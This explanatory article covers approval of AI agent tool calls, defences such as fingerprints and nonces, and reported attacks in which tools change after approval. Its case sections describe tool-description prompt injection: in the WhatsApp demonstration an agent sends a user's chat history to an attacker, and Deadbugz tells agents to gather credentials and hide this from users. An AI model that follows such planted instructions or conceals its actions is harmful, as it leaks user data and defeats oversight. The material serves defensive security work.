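# Approval of AI agent tool use, and attacks that change a tool after approval

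## What an agent's approval prompt covers

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that let it act outside the model, for example to send an email, edit a file, run a command or pay a bill. A wrong call to a tool can lose money or delete work, so many agents wait for approval before making consequential calls. An approval is a recorded decision by a person or an automated reviewer that a tool, or one call to it, may run. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

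A user's approval and the agent's action are separate events, sometimes months apart, and software has to connect them. How well it does so depends on what the approval refers to. Clicking "allow" can approve one specific payment, but in current products it can also approve any payment, or the use of anything a server offers from then on.

### One payment, from listing to execution

Suppose a small firm wants its agent to pay 20 dollars to a supplier, Northgate Paper. The firm has connected the agent to a payment service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for discovering and calling tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the protocol's three roles. The host is the application that runs the agent and shows approval prompts. The client is the part of the host that connects to a server.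 The server is the program that offers the tools, here the payment service.

The client first asks the server for a list of its tools, and the server returns a tool definition for each. A definition contains a name, a description and an input schema, according to the *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026). The schema is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts and the values allowed for each. The payment tool's name might be `send_payment`, its description "Pay a supplier from the company account", and its schema might require an account, an amount and a currency. The list of tools may change over time. In older accounts of MCP, the server registers its tools when a session opens, but the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

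The definitions then enter the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. According to Anthropic's documentation, the interface to its models builds a system prompt, the opening block of instructions, from the tool definitions and any instructions the developer has written. The model therefore receives the payment service's description of its tool alongside the developer's instructions.

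The model responds to the user's request by proposing a call to `send_payment` with Northgate's account number, an amount of 20, and US dollars as the currency. The proposal is only text in a fixed format, and no money has moved yet.

The host now compares the proposal with its rules. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, first runs hooks, which are small programs that a developer writes to inspect calls. It then checks, in order, rules that deny a call, rules that require asking for approval, the session's general permission mode, and rules that allow a call. A call goes to the function that consults an approver only if none of these steps has settled it, so the approver never sees a call that an allow rule has already permitted.

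If the question does reach an approver, the host holds the call until the approver answers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this interception as the primary, and often the only, defence against harmful agent actions. The approver need not be a person. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, its code editor, Visual Studio Code, has a setting that lets a language model judge each call and pass on to the user only those it does not approve.

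After approval, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the server makes the payment. The request also includes the protocol version and some details about the client. The Model Context Protocol specification does not require the request to identify which version of the tool definition the model or the approver had read.

### Four things an approval may refer to

A June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol specification required hosts to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. The requirement does not specify how much one act of consent covers, and hosts handle this in several ways.

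| The approval refers to | What it fixes | What it leaves open in the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| A server | The payment service | Which of the service's tools runs, including tools it adds later; who receives money, how much and how often |
| A tool name | `send_payment` on that service | The payee, the amount and the number of payments |
| A class of calls | For instance, payments to Northgate of up to 50 dollars | The exact amount, the number of payments, and any argument that the class does not mention |
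| One call with exact arguments | 20 dollars to Northgate's account | Whether the same payment may run again |

None of the four, taken alone, fixes what `send_payment` does when it runs.

Users can easily approve a whole server. Visual Studio Code has a checkbox for trusting all the tools from one MCP server. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single rule can match every tool from a named server. Because the rule matches names, it would also cover a refund tool that the payment service adds next month.

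A rule for one tool is narrower, but it still needs to identify the server as well as the tool, because the Model Context Protocol specification expects tool names to be unique only within a server. Two payment services may each offer a `send_payment` tool. Claude Code prevents this collision by including the server's name in the rule, but its allow rules for MCP tools can't specify arguments. A user can save "allow `send_payment`" but not "allow `send_payment` when the payee is Northgate". Anthropic's reason is that a match on one argument would not establish that the whole call is safe. This is fair, since a payment to the right payee could still be for a ruinous amount. A firm using such rules therefore has to choose between a prompt for every payment and no prompt for any, unless a developer writes a hook that checks the arguments.

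Approval of a class of calls is more common for terminal commands. GitHub's command-line agent accepts rules for all shell commands, for one family of commands or for a single command. The class is usually a prefix, the opening words of a command. According to Microsoft's documentation, approving a prefix also covers other arguments. If the firm's agent paid suppliers through a command-line program, the payee and the amount would be arguments after the prefix. A class can also be wider than it looks, because some programs run other programs, and a rule that allows one of them with any arguments allows whatever command follows. Anthropic calls patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments "fragile" for related reasons.

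Approving only exact arguments gives the narrowest scope, but it doesn't limit how long the approval lasts. A Claude Code rule with no wildcard matches one exact command and keeps matching it in later sessions. In the payment example, such a rule would fix the account and the 20 dollar amount but let the agent send the payment every day. Visual Studio Code's menus let the user choose what to allow and, separately, whether to allow it once, for the session or always. The last choice survives a restart. An approval that keeps authorizing calls after the first is a standing permission, whether or not the approver intended one. The user may want that for running a test suite, but probably not for a payment.

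### The matching rule

Any approval system must ensure that the action matches what the approver approved, and that the approval is still valid when the action runs. Kodathala and colleagues state the first requirement as a condition that the approval "commits to exactly the action that executes", and they add that an attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval. They take the idea partly from European payment regulation. By their account, those rules tie the code that a payer enters for a remote payment to a specific amount and payee, require that the payer see both, and invalidate the code if either changes.

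Binding an approval means tying it to particular details in this way, so that changing any of them invalidates it. To compare the approved call with the one about to run, software first puts each in a canonical form, an agreed way of writing data, so that the order of arguments doesn't matter. It then applies a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. In practice, any change to the data changes this value. If Δ is the approved call, C the step that puts it in canonical form and H the hash function, the system stores h = H(C(Δ)) with the approval. A later call Δ′ may run only if H(C(Δ′)) = h.

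A matching fingerprint shows that two calls are the same, but not whether the first has already run. The approval therefore also needs a nonce, which the system issues for one approval and accepts only once, and usually an expiry time. Kodathala and colleagues require both. They also require the system to mark the approval as used and release the call in one indivisible step, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed.

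Approval must also cover the call itself. When the agent writes the text of the prompt, it can describe a payment to one recipient while the call's arguments specify another, so the person approves only the description. The MCP specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server.

The underlying problem is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the interval between checking something and relying on it, during which it can change. Operating-system researchers described the problem in the 1970s. In the textbook case, a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a different file, and the program writes to that one. The remedy is to make sure the program uses the same object that passed the check. Claude Code does something similar with files. According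 to Anthropic, when a tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location that the permission check approved.

Agents have the same gap in more places. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and traced several lines of research to one defect, authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever". Examples include permissions that outlive their task, files that change after an agent reads them, and tools that a host vets only when it first encounters them. This grouping is Rashidi's interpretation, and Rashidi ran no experiment to test it. It suggests a common remedy, which is to check again immediately before use. Rashidi also notes that the papers on the gap and the papers on MCP do not cite one another.

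### Three ways for an approval to fail

**The action changes.** The approver accepts a payment of 20 dollars to Northgate, but before the call runs, someone or something changes the stored arguments to 2,000 dollars and another account. If the approval records only "yes" for the agent's current run, the system can't detect the change. Binding the approval to a fingerprint of the arguments makes the change detectable, because the new arguments have a different fingerprint. Kodathala and colleagues call an approval "substitutable" if a response given for one action lets a different one execute.

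**The approval is reused.** The payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost on the network, so the agent tries again. If the first approval still counts, Northgate is paid twice and receives 40 dollars. This is replay, the use of an approval after it has served its purpose, and it can happen by accident as easily as by attack. Binding the approval to the arguments does not prevent replay, because the arguments are still correct the second time. Preventing it requires a check on the nonce. A standing permission can produce the same double payment without any malfunction, because its rule allows both payments.

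**A tool can change while its name stays the same.** The firm approved `send_payment` in March. In June the service's operator, or an intruder in the operator's systems, alters the tool's definition or the code that runs when an agent calls it. Drift is any difference between the tool as approved and the current tool. It need not be malicious, because developers fix and extend their software. In an attack called a rug pull, someone offers a harmless tool, waits for approval and then makes it harmful. The payment can go wrong even if the name, account and amount all match a fresh, single-use approval. The corresponding check is pinning, in which the host stores the fingerprint or version of the approved tool and refuses any other version until someone approves it.

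The approval system designed by Kodathala and colleagues addresses altered and repeated payments but leaves replaced tools to other controls. The record it fingerprints covers the tool, its typed arguments, every recipient, the user, the session, the agent, and the times of issue and expiry. The record has no separate entry for the tool's description or code, and the threat model treats the machine that executes the call as trusted.

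### Why a change of wording can change what an agent does

The model reads a tool's description as guidance, whereas a function's description in ordinary software is documentation that has no effect on what the program does. Shen and colleagues point out that the model uses this description to decide whether and when to call the tool, although it is free text that the protocol does not validate. The input schema can also describe each argument, and the model reads those descriptions too. Anyone who can edit these fields can influence the agent without changing any code.

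Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that its Claude model kept needlessly adding "2025" to web searches, which skewed the results, and that a better tool description corrected this. The example shows that the wording of a description can change a model's behavior, but Anthropic gives no figures to show how reliably. A malicious edit to a description would reach the model the same way.

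In the payment example, the service's operator could rewrite the description of `send_payment` to give a new account for paper suppliers, without changing the code or the list of arguments. The model may then propose sending the 20 dollars to the wrong account. An approver who sees the exact arguments has a chance of catching this. If the tool's name has standing approval, however, the call matches the allow rule and nobody reviews it. Because all the definitions share one context, the new text could also affect how the model uses tools from other servers.

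A tool's definition can also affect whether a prompt appears at all. It may include annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour such as "read-only" or "destructive". In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) suggested that a host might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only and ask for confirmation of one marked as destructive. Under the specification, clients should distrust annotations unless they come from trusted servers. But the decision to trust a server is made earlier and doesn't cover later changes to its annotations. If the payment service relabels `send_payment` as read-only after the firm has come to trust it, a host that follows the hint will send the money without asking anyone.

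## Reported cases of approved components being replaced

Since 2025, security researchers have published cases in which an approved component changed, or could have changed, without a new approval. Some are laboratory demonstrations, others are flaws that vendors patched before any known exploitation, and a few are attacks on the public. In nearly all of them, a person or program trusted a label, such as a tool's name or a package's version number, while someone else could change what the label referred to.

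### An approved name and a new command

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, lets a project include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name and a command that starts the server on the developer's machine. Cursor asked the developer to approve an entry the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name alone. Anyone who could edit the file could replace an approved entry's command, and Cursor would run the new one without another prompt. The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, called the flaw MCPoison.

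Programming teams usually share such files through a repository, a common store of a project's code, so one person may approve an entry that a colleague can edit. In their test, the researchers put a harmless command in the shared file and waited for the victim to approve it. They then replaced it with a command that gave them remote control of the victim's machine. Cursor ran the new command the next time the victim synchronized or reopened the project, and every time the victim opened it after that.

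To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs write access to the shared repository or some way to alter files on the developer's machine. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the public record of the vulnerability, therefore lists the privileges required as high, but it scores the severity at 7.2 out of 10. The main danger is that one dishonest colleague, or someone using one stolen account, could attack everyone else on the project.

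Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the fix, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. An extra space rarely alters what a command does, so a few of these prompts will be unnecessary. Even with the fix, an unchanged command can run changed code, because many commands fetch a package by name and the publisher may have updated the package since the approval.

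No source identifies anyone who lost data through MCPoison. The MITRE record includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that entry on 4 August 2025, a day before Check Point published its account, so it does not cover any later attacks on developers who were slow to update.

### A description that changed on the second launch

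Three months before Check Point's report, researchers showed that an attacker could exploit an old approval by changing only a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to two MCP servers. One was a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day.

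When the agent software first launched the second server, the tool's description mentioned only facts, and the user approved it. At the second launch, the server returned the same tool name with a new description, which contained instructions to send outgoing WhatsApp messages to a different number and include earlier conversations in them. In Cursor, the agent followed these instructions and sent the user's chat history to that number.

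The attack could work without the agent calling the fact tool, because the changed description was in the model's context alongside the WhatsApp tools. Invariant Labs point out that, for the same reason, isolating the malicious server's code from the rest of the computer would not have helped. Some clients showed users a tool's description at installation but did not notify them when it changed.

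The user could still have stopped the message, because both Cursor and Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each call. However, the confirmation box showed only the recipient's phone number, which few people would check against their contacts. The message looked like a short greeting because the copied conversations were further along in the same field, past the right-hand edge, and the box had no visible scrollbar. Binding the approval to the exact arguments would not have blocked this call, since the user had accepted the arguments that ran.

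Invariant Labs ran a second experiment with no malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent disclosed the user's contacts after reading it. This attack was somewhat harder to carry out. The researchers suggest that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. A host that compares tool definitions with the approved ones would catch the first attack but miss the second, which changed no approved component.

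Both experiments were laboratory demonstrations on the researchers' own setup. They show that the attacks can work, but Invariant Labs does not say how many trials it ran, so readers cannot judge how reliably they work. The researchers did not announce a patch from any vendor, but they promoted their own scanner for MCP servers.

### Two packages that an update made malicious

In September 2025, a developer used a delayed change to attack users of `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server for sending email. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, had put the server's original code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The developer copied it and published it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi, a security company whose scanner flagged the package, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of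 every email to an address the developer controlled. The tool still delivered each email and reported success, so the agent's user saw nothing unusual.

According to Koi, nothing else changed in that version. If so, the tool kept its name, description and input schema, and a fingerprint of its definition would still have matched. Approving each email individually would not have exposed the theft either, because the approver would have seen the correct recipient and text that the agent proposed, and the server would have added the extra recipient afterwards. Software could have detected the change only by comparing the package's code or version with the one the user had originally accepted.

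Koi guessed that attackers stole between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave about 300 organizations, and that each lost 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025), however, reported only 1,643 downloads in total, and some of those may not have been working installations.

The Hacker News reports that the developer uploaded `postmark-mcp` on 15 September and released the malicious version 1.0.16 on 17 September, so the package was harmless for about two days, whereas Koi wrote of tools that stay legitimate for months before becoming malicious. Anyone who installed the latest version after that release received the malicious code from the start. Only people who installed an earlier version and then updated had an accepted tool replaced, and neither source estimates how many did.

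The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it. Postmark said it had no involvement and had never published its server on npm. It told users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

A second package from the same month, `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, gave agents a tool for running commands and was harmless for longer. Koi reports that the package's publisher uploaded a legitimate version on 6 September 2025 and a malicious one on 30 September, and that it gathered hundreds of installations in between. During installation and whenever the server started, the malicious version opened a connection that let an outsider run commands on the machine. Users had already accepted a tool that could run any command for their agent, so the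 attacker did not need to ask for wider permissions.

According to Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert*, one of the company's researchers reported the package to npm on 1 October, and npm removed it. Private copies may have remained available inside companies. The hundreds of installations show that people used the harmless version, but they don't show how many of those people received the update.

### A server that changes after three calls

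*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an attack, found in August 2026, that was designed to get past a brief test. A live MCP server called `productivity-suite` offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarizing it. The server counted each client's calls and, after the third, returned new tool definitions that directed the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to conceal this from the user. Fogel, a security researcher at Pillar Security, confirmed the switch by sending harmless text to the server and reading its public source code.

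The server also advertised support for a standard MCP feature that lets compatible clients refresh their tool lists, so a client could receive the new instructions the same way it receives ordinary updates. A reviewer who tried the tools once or twice would have seen only the harmless definitions.

The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposals to change someone else's code. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 of them to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the server to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine, and two were for directory listings. Fogel names no victims and found that none of the pull requests had been merged through GitHub's usual mechanism. At the time of the check, 19 were closed and four were still open.

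Deadbugz and `postmark-mcp` require different checks. The Deadbugz server's code contained the malicious text from the beginning, so keeping to one version of the code would not have helped, but a fingerprint of the tool definitions would have stopped matching after the third call. With `postmark-mcp`, the code changed while the tool definition stayed the same, so keeping to one version was the check needed. Fogel recommends that clients store a fingerprint at approval and ask again when it no longer matches. This would not detect a change like the one in `postmark-mcp`, because the fingerprint covers only the information the server sends the client about its tools.

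### Whether rug pulls have happened in production

Published summaries disagree on whether a rug pull has occurred outside a laboratory. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* (2026) reports no confirmed incident with a named victim as of April 2026. It excludes `postmark-mcp` on the grounds that the package was malicious when users first installed it. Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack* (2026) lists five incidents that it says "prove the pattern works in production".

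Four of Waxell's five examples do not support that claim. MCPoison was a patched flaw with no recorded exploitation. Waxell says that a cloned server for the Oura fitness ring contained malware from its first version. The leaks from the agent Clawdbot came from insecure default settings. In the last of the four, a demonstration, researchers planted instructions in a public GitHub discussion, and Waxell notes that the tool involved never changed.

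PolicyLayer's objection about `postmark-mcp` holds for people who installed the package after the malicious release, but not for earlier users, according to the version history in Koi's report. Earlier users who updated received a server whose behavior had changed while its definition stayed the same, which PolicyLayer also counts as a rug pull.

The incident reports give limited evidence that approved components have been replaced in real attacks. Attackers published two working MCP packages, people downloaded them, and an update then made each one malicious. No report identifies a user who accepted the harmless version and lost data to the later one. Deadbugz is the closest real attack to a rug pull that changes a tool's definition, and it has no known victims.

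PolicyLayer and Waxell both sell products that restrict or monitor agents' tools. PolicyLayer would have benefited from finding incidents, which makes its cautious conclusion more credible. Waxell, relying on a news report, says that `postmark-mcp` may have exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day at each of about 500 organizations. Koi had estimated the same range as the total for 300 organizations, so Waxell's upper figure is 500 times Koi's. Waxell's product computes its fingerprint from a tool's name, description and input schema, so it would probably have missed the change in `postmark-mcp`. Waxell acknowledges that pinning the package version would have helped.

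### Version tags and dependencies

The best-documented attacks of this kind involve software that builds and tests other software. A GitHub Action is a reusable step that a project can include in its automated build. Projects commonly refer to an action by a tag, such as v45. In the version-control system Git, a tag is a label that points to a commit, which is a saved state of the code. Anyone with sufficient access can point the tag to a different commit, even though it looks like a fixed version number. A commit's own identifier can't be moved this way because it is a hash of the commit's contents and history.

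On 14 March 2025 an attacker moved the tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that reports which files a proposed change affects. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 tags that all pointed to one malicious commit. A project that had not changed the version in its settings for years would still run the new code at its next build. That code took secrets such as access keys from the build machine's memory and printed them in the build log, which is public for many open-source projects.

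The attacker had also exploited an automatic approval to get the malicious commit into the repository. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attacker disguised the commit as the work of Renovate, a program that updates software dependencies, and added it to one of Renovate's genuine pull requests. The repository was set to merge these requests automatically, so it accepted the commit. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) adds that an earlier breach of another action may have given the attacker the necessary access.

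This attack affected more than 23,000 repositories, according to a security advisory reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, although a repository could leak secrets only if its build ran while the tags were compromised. GCVE's vulnerability record (2025) classes exploitation as "active". The maintainers moved the tags back, according to Semgrep's *Popular GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files is compromised* (2025), and version 46.0.1 contained the fix. CISA told affected projects to replace every exposed secret, because restoring a tag does not secure keys that have already leaked.

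Attackers have since repeated the method. In March 2026 they moved nearly all the tags of the action for Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, counted 76 of 77 tags, and Snyk counted 75 of 76. Trivy's team had replaced its credentials after an earlier intrusion but missed some that still worked. Snyk notes that the malicious code stole secrets and then ran the real scan, so the builds appeared normal. Two months later, Robert reported, an attacker moved 53 tags of another action in just over three minutes. Only projects that referred to the action by its full commit identifier were safe. That precaution was already well known after the March 2025 attack, so the later thefts suggest many projects had not adopted it.

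An update can also add a malicious dependency without changing the approved code. In a campaign called GlassWorm, attackers published harmless-looking extensions for code editors and waited for people to install them. Koi found that a later update listed a second, malicious extension as a dependency of the first, so the editor installed the second one for every existing user. Scanning the first extension's code for malware would have found nothing, because the update changed only its list of dependencies.

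The same weakness could affect an agent skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. If a user approves a skill by name, its publisher can later replace the instructions. The weakness could also affect the model itself, because the provider that hosts it decides which version a given name refers to. The customer can't compute a fingerprint of files on the provider's servers, so they have to rely on the provider's statements or on repeated tests of the model's behavior. Both arguments are by analogy with the attacks on packages and tags.

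### A link that was misleading from the start

Users can also be misled about what they are approving, even if nothing changes afterward. *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026 by the cloud security company Wiz, describes an attack that uses symbolic links, which are files that redirect any program opening them to another location. Wiz prepared a repository in which a link called `project_settings.json` led outside the project to a file that controls who can log in to the computer. Instructions in the repository asked the agent to edit the settings file. In Cursor and Google's Antigravity, the user saw a request to edit `project_settings.json`, but accepting it changed the login file.

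Wiz found related problems in six coding assistants. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning text correctly identified the file the link pointed to, but the approval prompt showed the user only the link's name. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered a way to undo the edit. Augment did not ask for confirmation.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not announced a fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had agreed to trust the directory at the start of the session and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that people cannot give informed consent when the prompt conceals which file will change. Wiz's argument is stronger, since trusting a project's files is not obviously the same as trusting the project with files elsewhere on the computer.

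Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and does not resolve the discrepancy. Both companies agree that Claude Code now warns users about such links.

Claude Code's check that a path still leads to the approved location would not have helped in Wiz's test, because the link led to the same file throughout. In such a case, the prompt has to show the user where the link leads, and the assistant has to wait for the user's answer before it writes.

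### Why the cases do not show how common replacement is

Case reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Koi's scanner caught `postmark-mcp` because a new version behaved differently, and the attacker had left the destination address in plain view. A subtler change might have gone unreported. The reports also don't include how many tools people approved over the same period, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of attack. Their counts of downloads and repositories show how many users an attack might have reached, which can be far more than the number it harmed.

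The reported cases don't include harmless updates, such as spelling corrections, because people don't write incident reports about them. A host that asked for approval after every change would interrupt users for those updates too, and the cases can't be used to estimate how many such prompts a user would see for each real attack. They also can't show that a new prompt would have stopped an attack. The corrected version of Cursor shows the developer that an entry has changed, but a developer who routinely accepts colleagues' changes might accept a malicious one too.

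| Case | How far it got | Label that was trusted | Content that changed | Check that would have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPoison | Patched flaw, no recorded exploitation | Name of a configuration entry | Command that starts the server | Compare the whole entry with the approved one |
| WhatsApp demonstration | Laboratory | Tool name | Tool description | Compare the definition at every launch |
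| `postmark-mcp` | Public release, 1,643 downloads | Package name | One line of server code | Compare the package's version or code |
| `mcp-runcommand-server` | Public release, hundreds of installations | Package name | Installation script and server code | Compare the package's version or code |
| Deadbugz | Live server, no known victims | Server and tool names | Tool definitions, after three calls | Compare definitions whenever the client refreshes them |
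| `tj-actions` and Trivy | Attacks that reached users | Version tag | Commit behind the tag | Refer to the full commit identifier |
| GlassWorm | Attack on the public | Name of an editor extension | List of required extensions | Ask again when the list changes |
| GhostApproval | Laboratory, fixed by three vendors | File name in the prompt | Nothing; the name hid the real target | Show where the link leads before asking |

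## Why an approval without a single-use number is a standing permission

In most of the reported cases, someone changed a component after a user had approved it. An approval can also fail when nothing changes, because the same call can run again. A nonce, or single-use number, prevents this. Without one, even an approval for one exact call lets that call run any number of times until the approval expires.

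### Why the checker has to accept the second request

Suppose a program, the checker, receives each of the agent's calls to the payment service together with an approval. It lets a call through if the approver's signature is valid, the call's fingerprint matches the one in the approval, and the approval has not expired.

The agent submits the $20 payment to Northgate Paper with a ten-minute approval, and the checker accepts it. A minute later, the checker receives the same call with the same approval, which has nine minutes left. The signature is still valid and the fingerprint still matches, because the signed data and the arguments haven't changed. If the checker kept no record of the first request, it can't distinguish the second from it, so it must accept both. It must also accept every further repeat of the call until the approval expires.

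A signature establishes who gave an approval, and an expiry time limits how long it lasts, but neither limits how many times the approval can be used. If an agent can make r calls a second and an approval lasts T seconds, the agent can use it for up to r × T calls. At one call a second, a ten-minute approval meant for a single 20-dollar payment allows up to 600 payments, totaling 12,000 dollars.

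A shorter expiry reduces the number of payments an approval allows, but the approval can still be reused. At one call a second, a 30-second approval allows 30 payments, or 600 dollars, and a program that sends 100 calls a second could make 3,000 payments in that time. An expiry short enough to allow only one payment would also reject legitimate calls delayed by a slow network.

A unique number in the approval doesn't prevent reuse by itself, because a copy of the approval contains the same number and an equally valid signature. Some part of the system must record the number's use and refuse it afterwards. This can be the checker or another component, such as a payment service that refuses any payment whose reference it has already processed.

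*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) lists ordinary agent behaviors that can submit the same payment authorization twice: automatic retries, parallel tasks and replaying recorded requests during debugging. It also considers an attacker who copies valid authorizations from system logs. The copied authorization is genuine, so a check for forgeries would not catch it.

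### Limiting the number of calls and limiting their content

An approval can include a nonce (a single-use number) to limit how many calls it allows and a fingerprint to fix what each call does. The table shows what a ten-minute approval permits with and without each, assuming one call a second.

| The signed approval contains | What it permits | Most that can leave the account |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only | 600 payments of any amount to anyone | The whole balance |
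| Expiry and fingerprint of the call | 600 payments of 20 dollars to Northgate | 12,000 dollars |
| Expiry and nonce | One payment of any amount to anyone | The whole balance |
| Expiry, nonce and fingerprint of the call | One payment of 20 dollars to Northgate | 20 dollars |

A nonce without a fingerprint is like the six-digit login code that many websites use. The code works only once, but it isn't tied to a particular action, so an agent that obtains one can use it for a different call.

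The signature also has to cover the nonce and the fingerprint together. If the approver's device signed them separately, someone could combine the fingerprint from a payment that had already run with an unused nonce from another approval.

### A protocol that allows one payment

Agent Step-Up (ASU), an approval system that Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026, has all the parts a sound protocol needs. A separate program, the gateway, runs on a machine that the agent can't reach and carries out every consequential action. The agent has only a token that identifies its session. The steps for the Northgate payment are as follows.

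1. The agent sends the gateway its proposed call. The gateway puts the call in canonical form, which for other tools includes writing file paths in full and email addresses in lower case. It rejects any argument that the tool's schema does not list.
2. The gateway computes the fingerprint h of the result, which includes the issue and expiry times. It stores the call as pending, with an identifier and a nonce, and returns only the identifier to the agent.
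3. The user opens a page on their phone, which shows the payment as the gateway stored it. If the user approves, the phone signs a value computed from h, the identifier and the nonce.
4. The gateway verifies the signature with the user's public key and changes the status from pending to approved.
5. The agent asks again, giving the identifier. In one indivisible step, the gateway changes the status from approved to consumed.
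6. The gateway executes the call that it stored in step 2.

The value that the phone signs is

c = H(C({tag, h, id, n, g}))

where C and H are again the canonical-form step and the hash function, id is the approval's identifier and n is the nonce. The tag is a fixed label for this kind of message. The last item, g, is empty unless the user has also approved similar calls in future. Each item has its own named field because simply joining the values would be ambiguous. An identifier of 12 followed by a nonce of 345 gives the same digits as an identifier of 123 followed by a nonce of 45, so one signature could fit two approvals.

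Step 6 prevents the arguments from being swapped after approval. The agent can send new arguments in step 5, but the gateway never executes them. If their fingerprint differs from h, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing.

A stored call can still be out of date. The firm's bookkeeper might pay Northgate by hand while the approval is waiting. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides on agent systems, recommends checking the relevant facts again just before execution. Its example is a makeup quiz, which the software may publish only if no student has attempted it and it's still unpublished. Here, the software would check that the invoice is still unpaid. This check also prevents a second payment if the agent mistakenly requests another approval for an invoice it has already paid. A nonce can't prevent that, because the new approval has a new nonce, and a busy approver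 may well accept it.

### Two requests at the same moment

Keeping a record of used approvals does not prevent reuse if two requests can both read the record before either updates it. Suppose requests A and B arrive together with the same approval. A reads the status and finds "approved". Before A changes it, B reads the status and also finds "approved". Both requests then set it to "consumed", and both payments go out, so Northgate receives 40 dollars.

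To close the gap, the database has to check and change the status in a single operation that sets it to "consumed" only if it is still "approved" and reports whether it made the change. The change succeeds for only one request, and only that request may pay. Lan and colleagues use an equivalent command that creates a record of the nonce only if none exists. Chio's *execution_nonce.rs*, part of an open-source program that authorizes agents' tool calls, uses a lock, so each request waits until the previous one has finished with the record.

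All the machines that can execute the payment must share one record of used nonces. If three servers each keep their own list, each will accept the approval once, and Northgate can receive 60 dollars. Lan and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if storage gives every server the same answer. For the same reason, a program that checks approvals offline can confirm the signature but can't check whether another program has already used the approval.

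For payments, it is usually better for the gateway to mark the approval as consumed before paying, in case it crashes between the two steps. Northgate then gets nothing, and the user has to approve again. If the gateway paid first, a crash could leave the payment completed and the approval still usable. If the confirmation is lost, the gateway should look up the original payment and report its outcome to the agent instead of paying again.

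### How long to remember a used nonce

A checker must remember a used nonce at least until the approval expires. Suppose an approval is valid from 10:00 to 10:10 and the agent uses it at 10:01. If the checker deletes its record of the nonce at 10:05, it will accept a copy of the approval at 10:06, because the signature is valid and the nonce looks new. After 10:10 the checker can delete the record, because the expiry check will reject any copy. If an approval had no expiry, the checker would have to keep the record forever.

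Chio's code applies this rule by passing the expiry time to the store of used nonces, and a comment explains the risk of deleting a record early. Each nonce lasts 30 seconds by default and is tied to the agent, its permission, the server, the tool and a hash of the arguments. Chio checks the expiry, these details and the signature before it marks the nonce as used. If it marked the nonce first, anyone who had seen it could use it up by submitting it with the wrong arguments.

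The main gap in this protection is that Chio leaves it off by default, so an installation with unchanged settings issues no nonces. When it is turned on, Chio's built-in store keeps its records in memory and holds at most 16,384 of them, discarding the oldest when it is full. If agents make more calls than that within 30 seconds, about 546 a second, the store can discard the record of a nonce that is still valid. A restart also empties the store. Developers can substitute a permanent database, which would avoid both problems.

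Differences between machines' clocks also affect how long a checker has to keep its record of used nonces. Lan and colleagues suggest accepting small differences, for example five seconds. A checker that accepts approvals up to five seconds after they expire has to keep their used nonces for those five seconds as well.

### What the formal proofs establish

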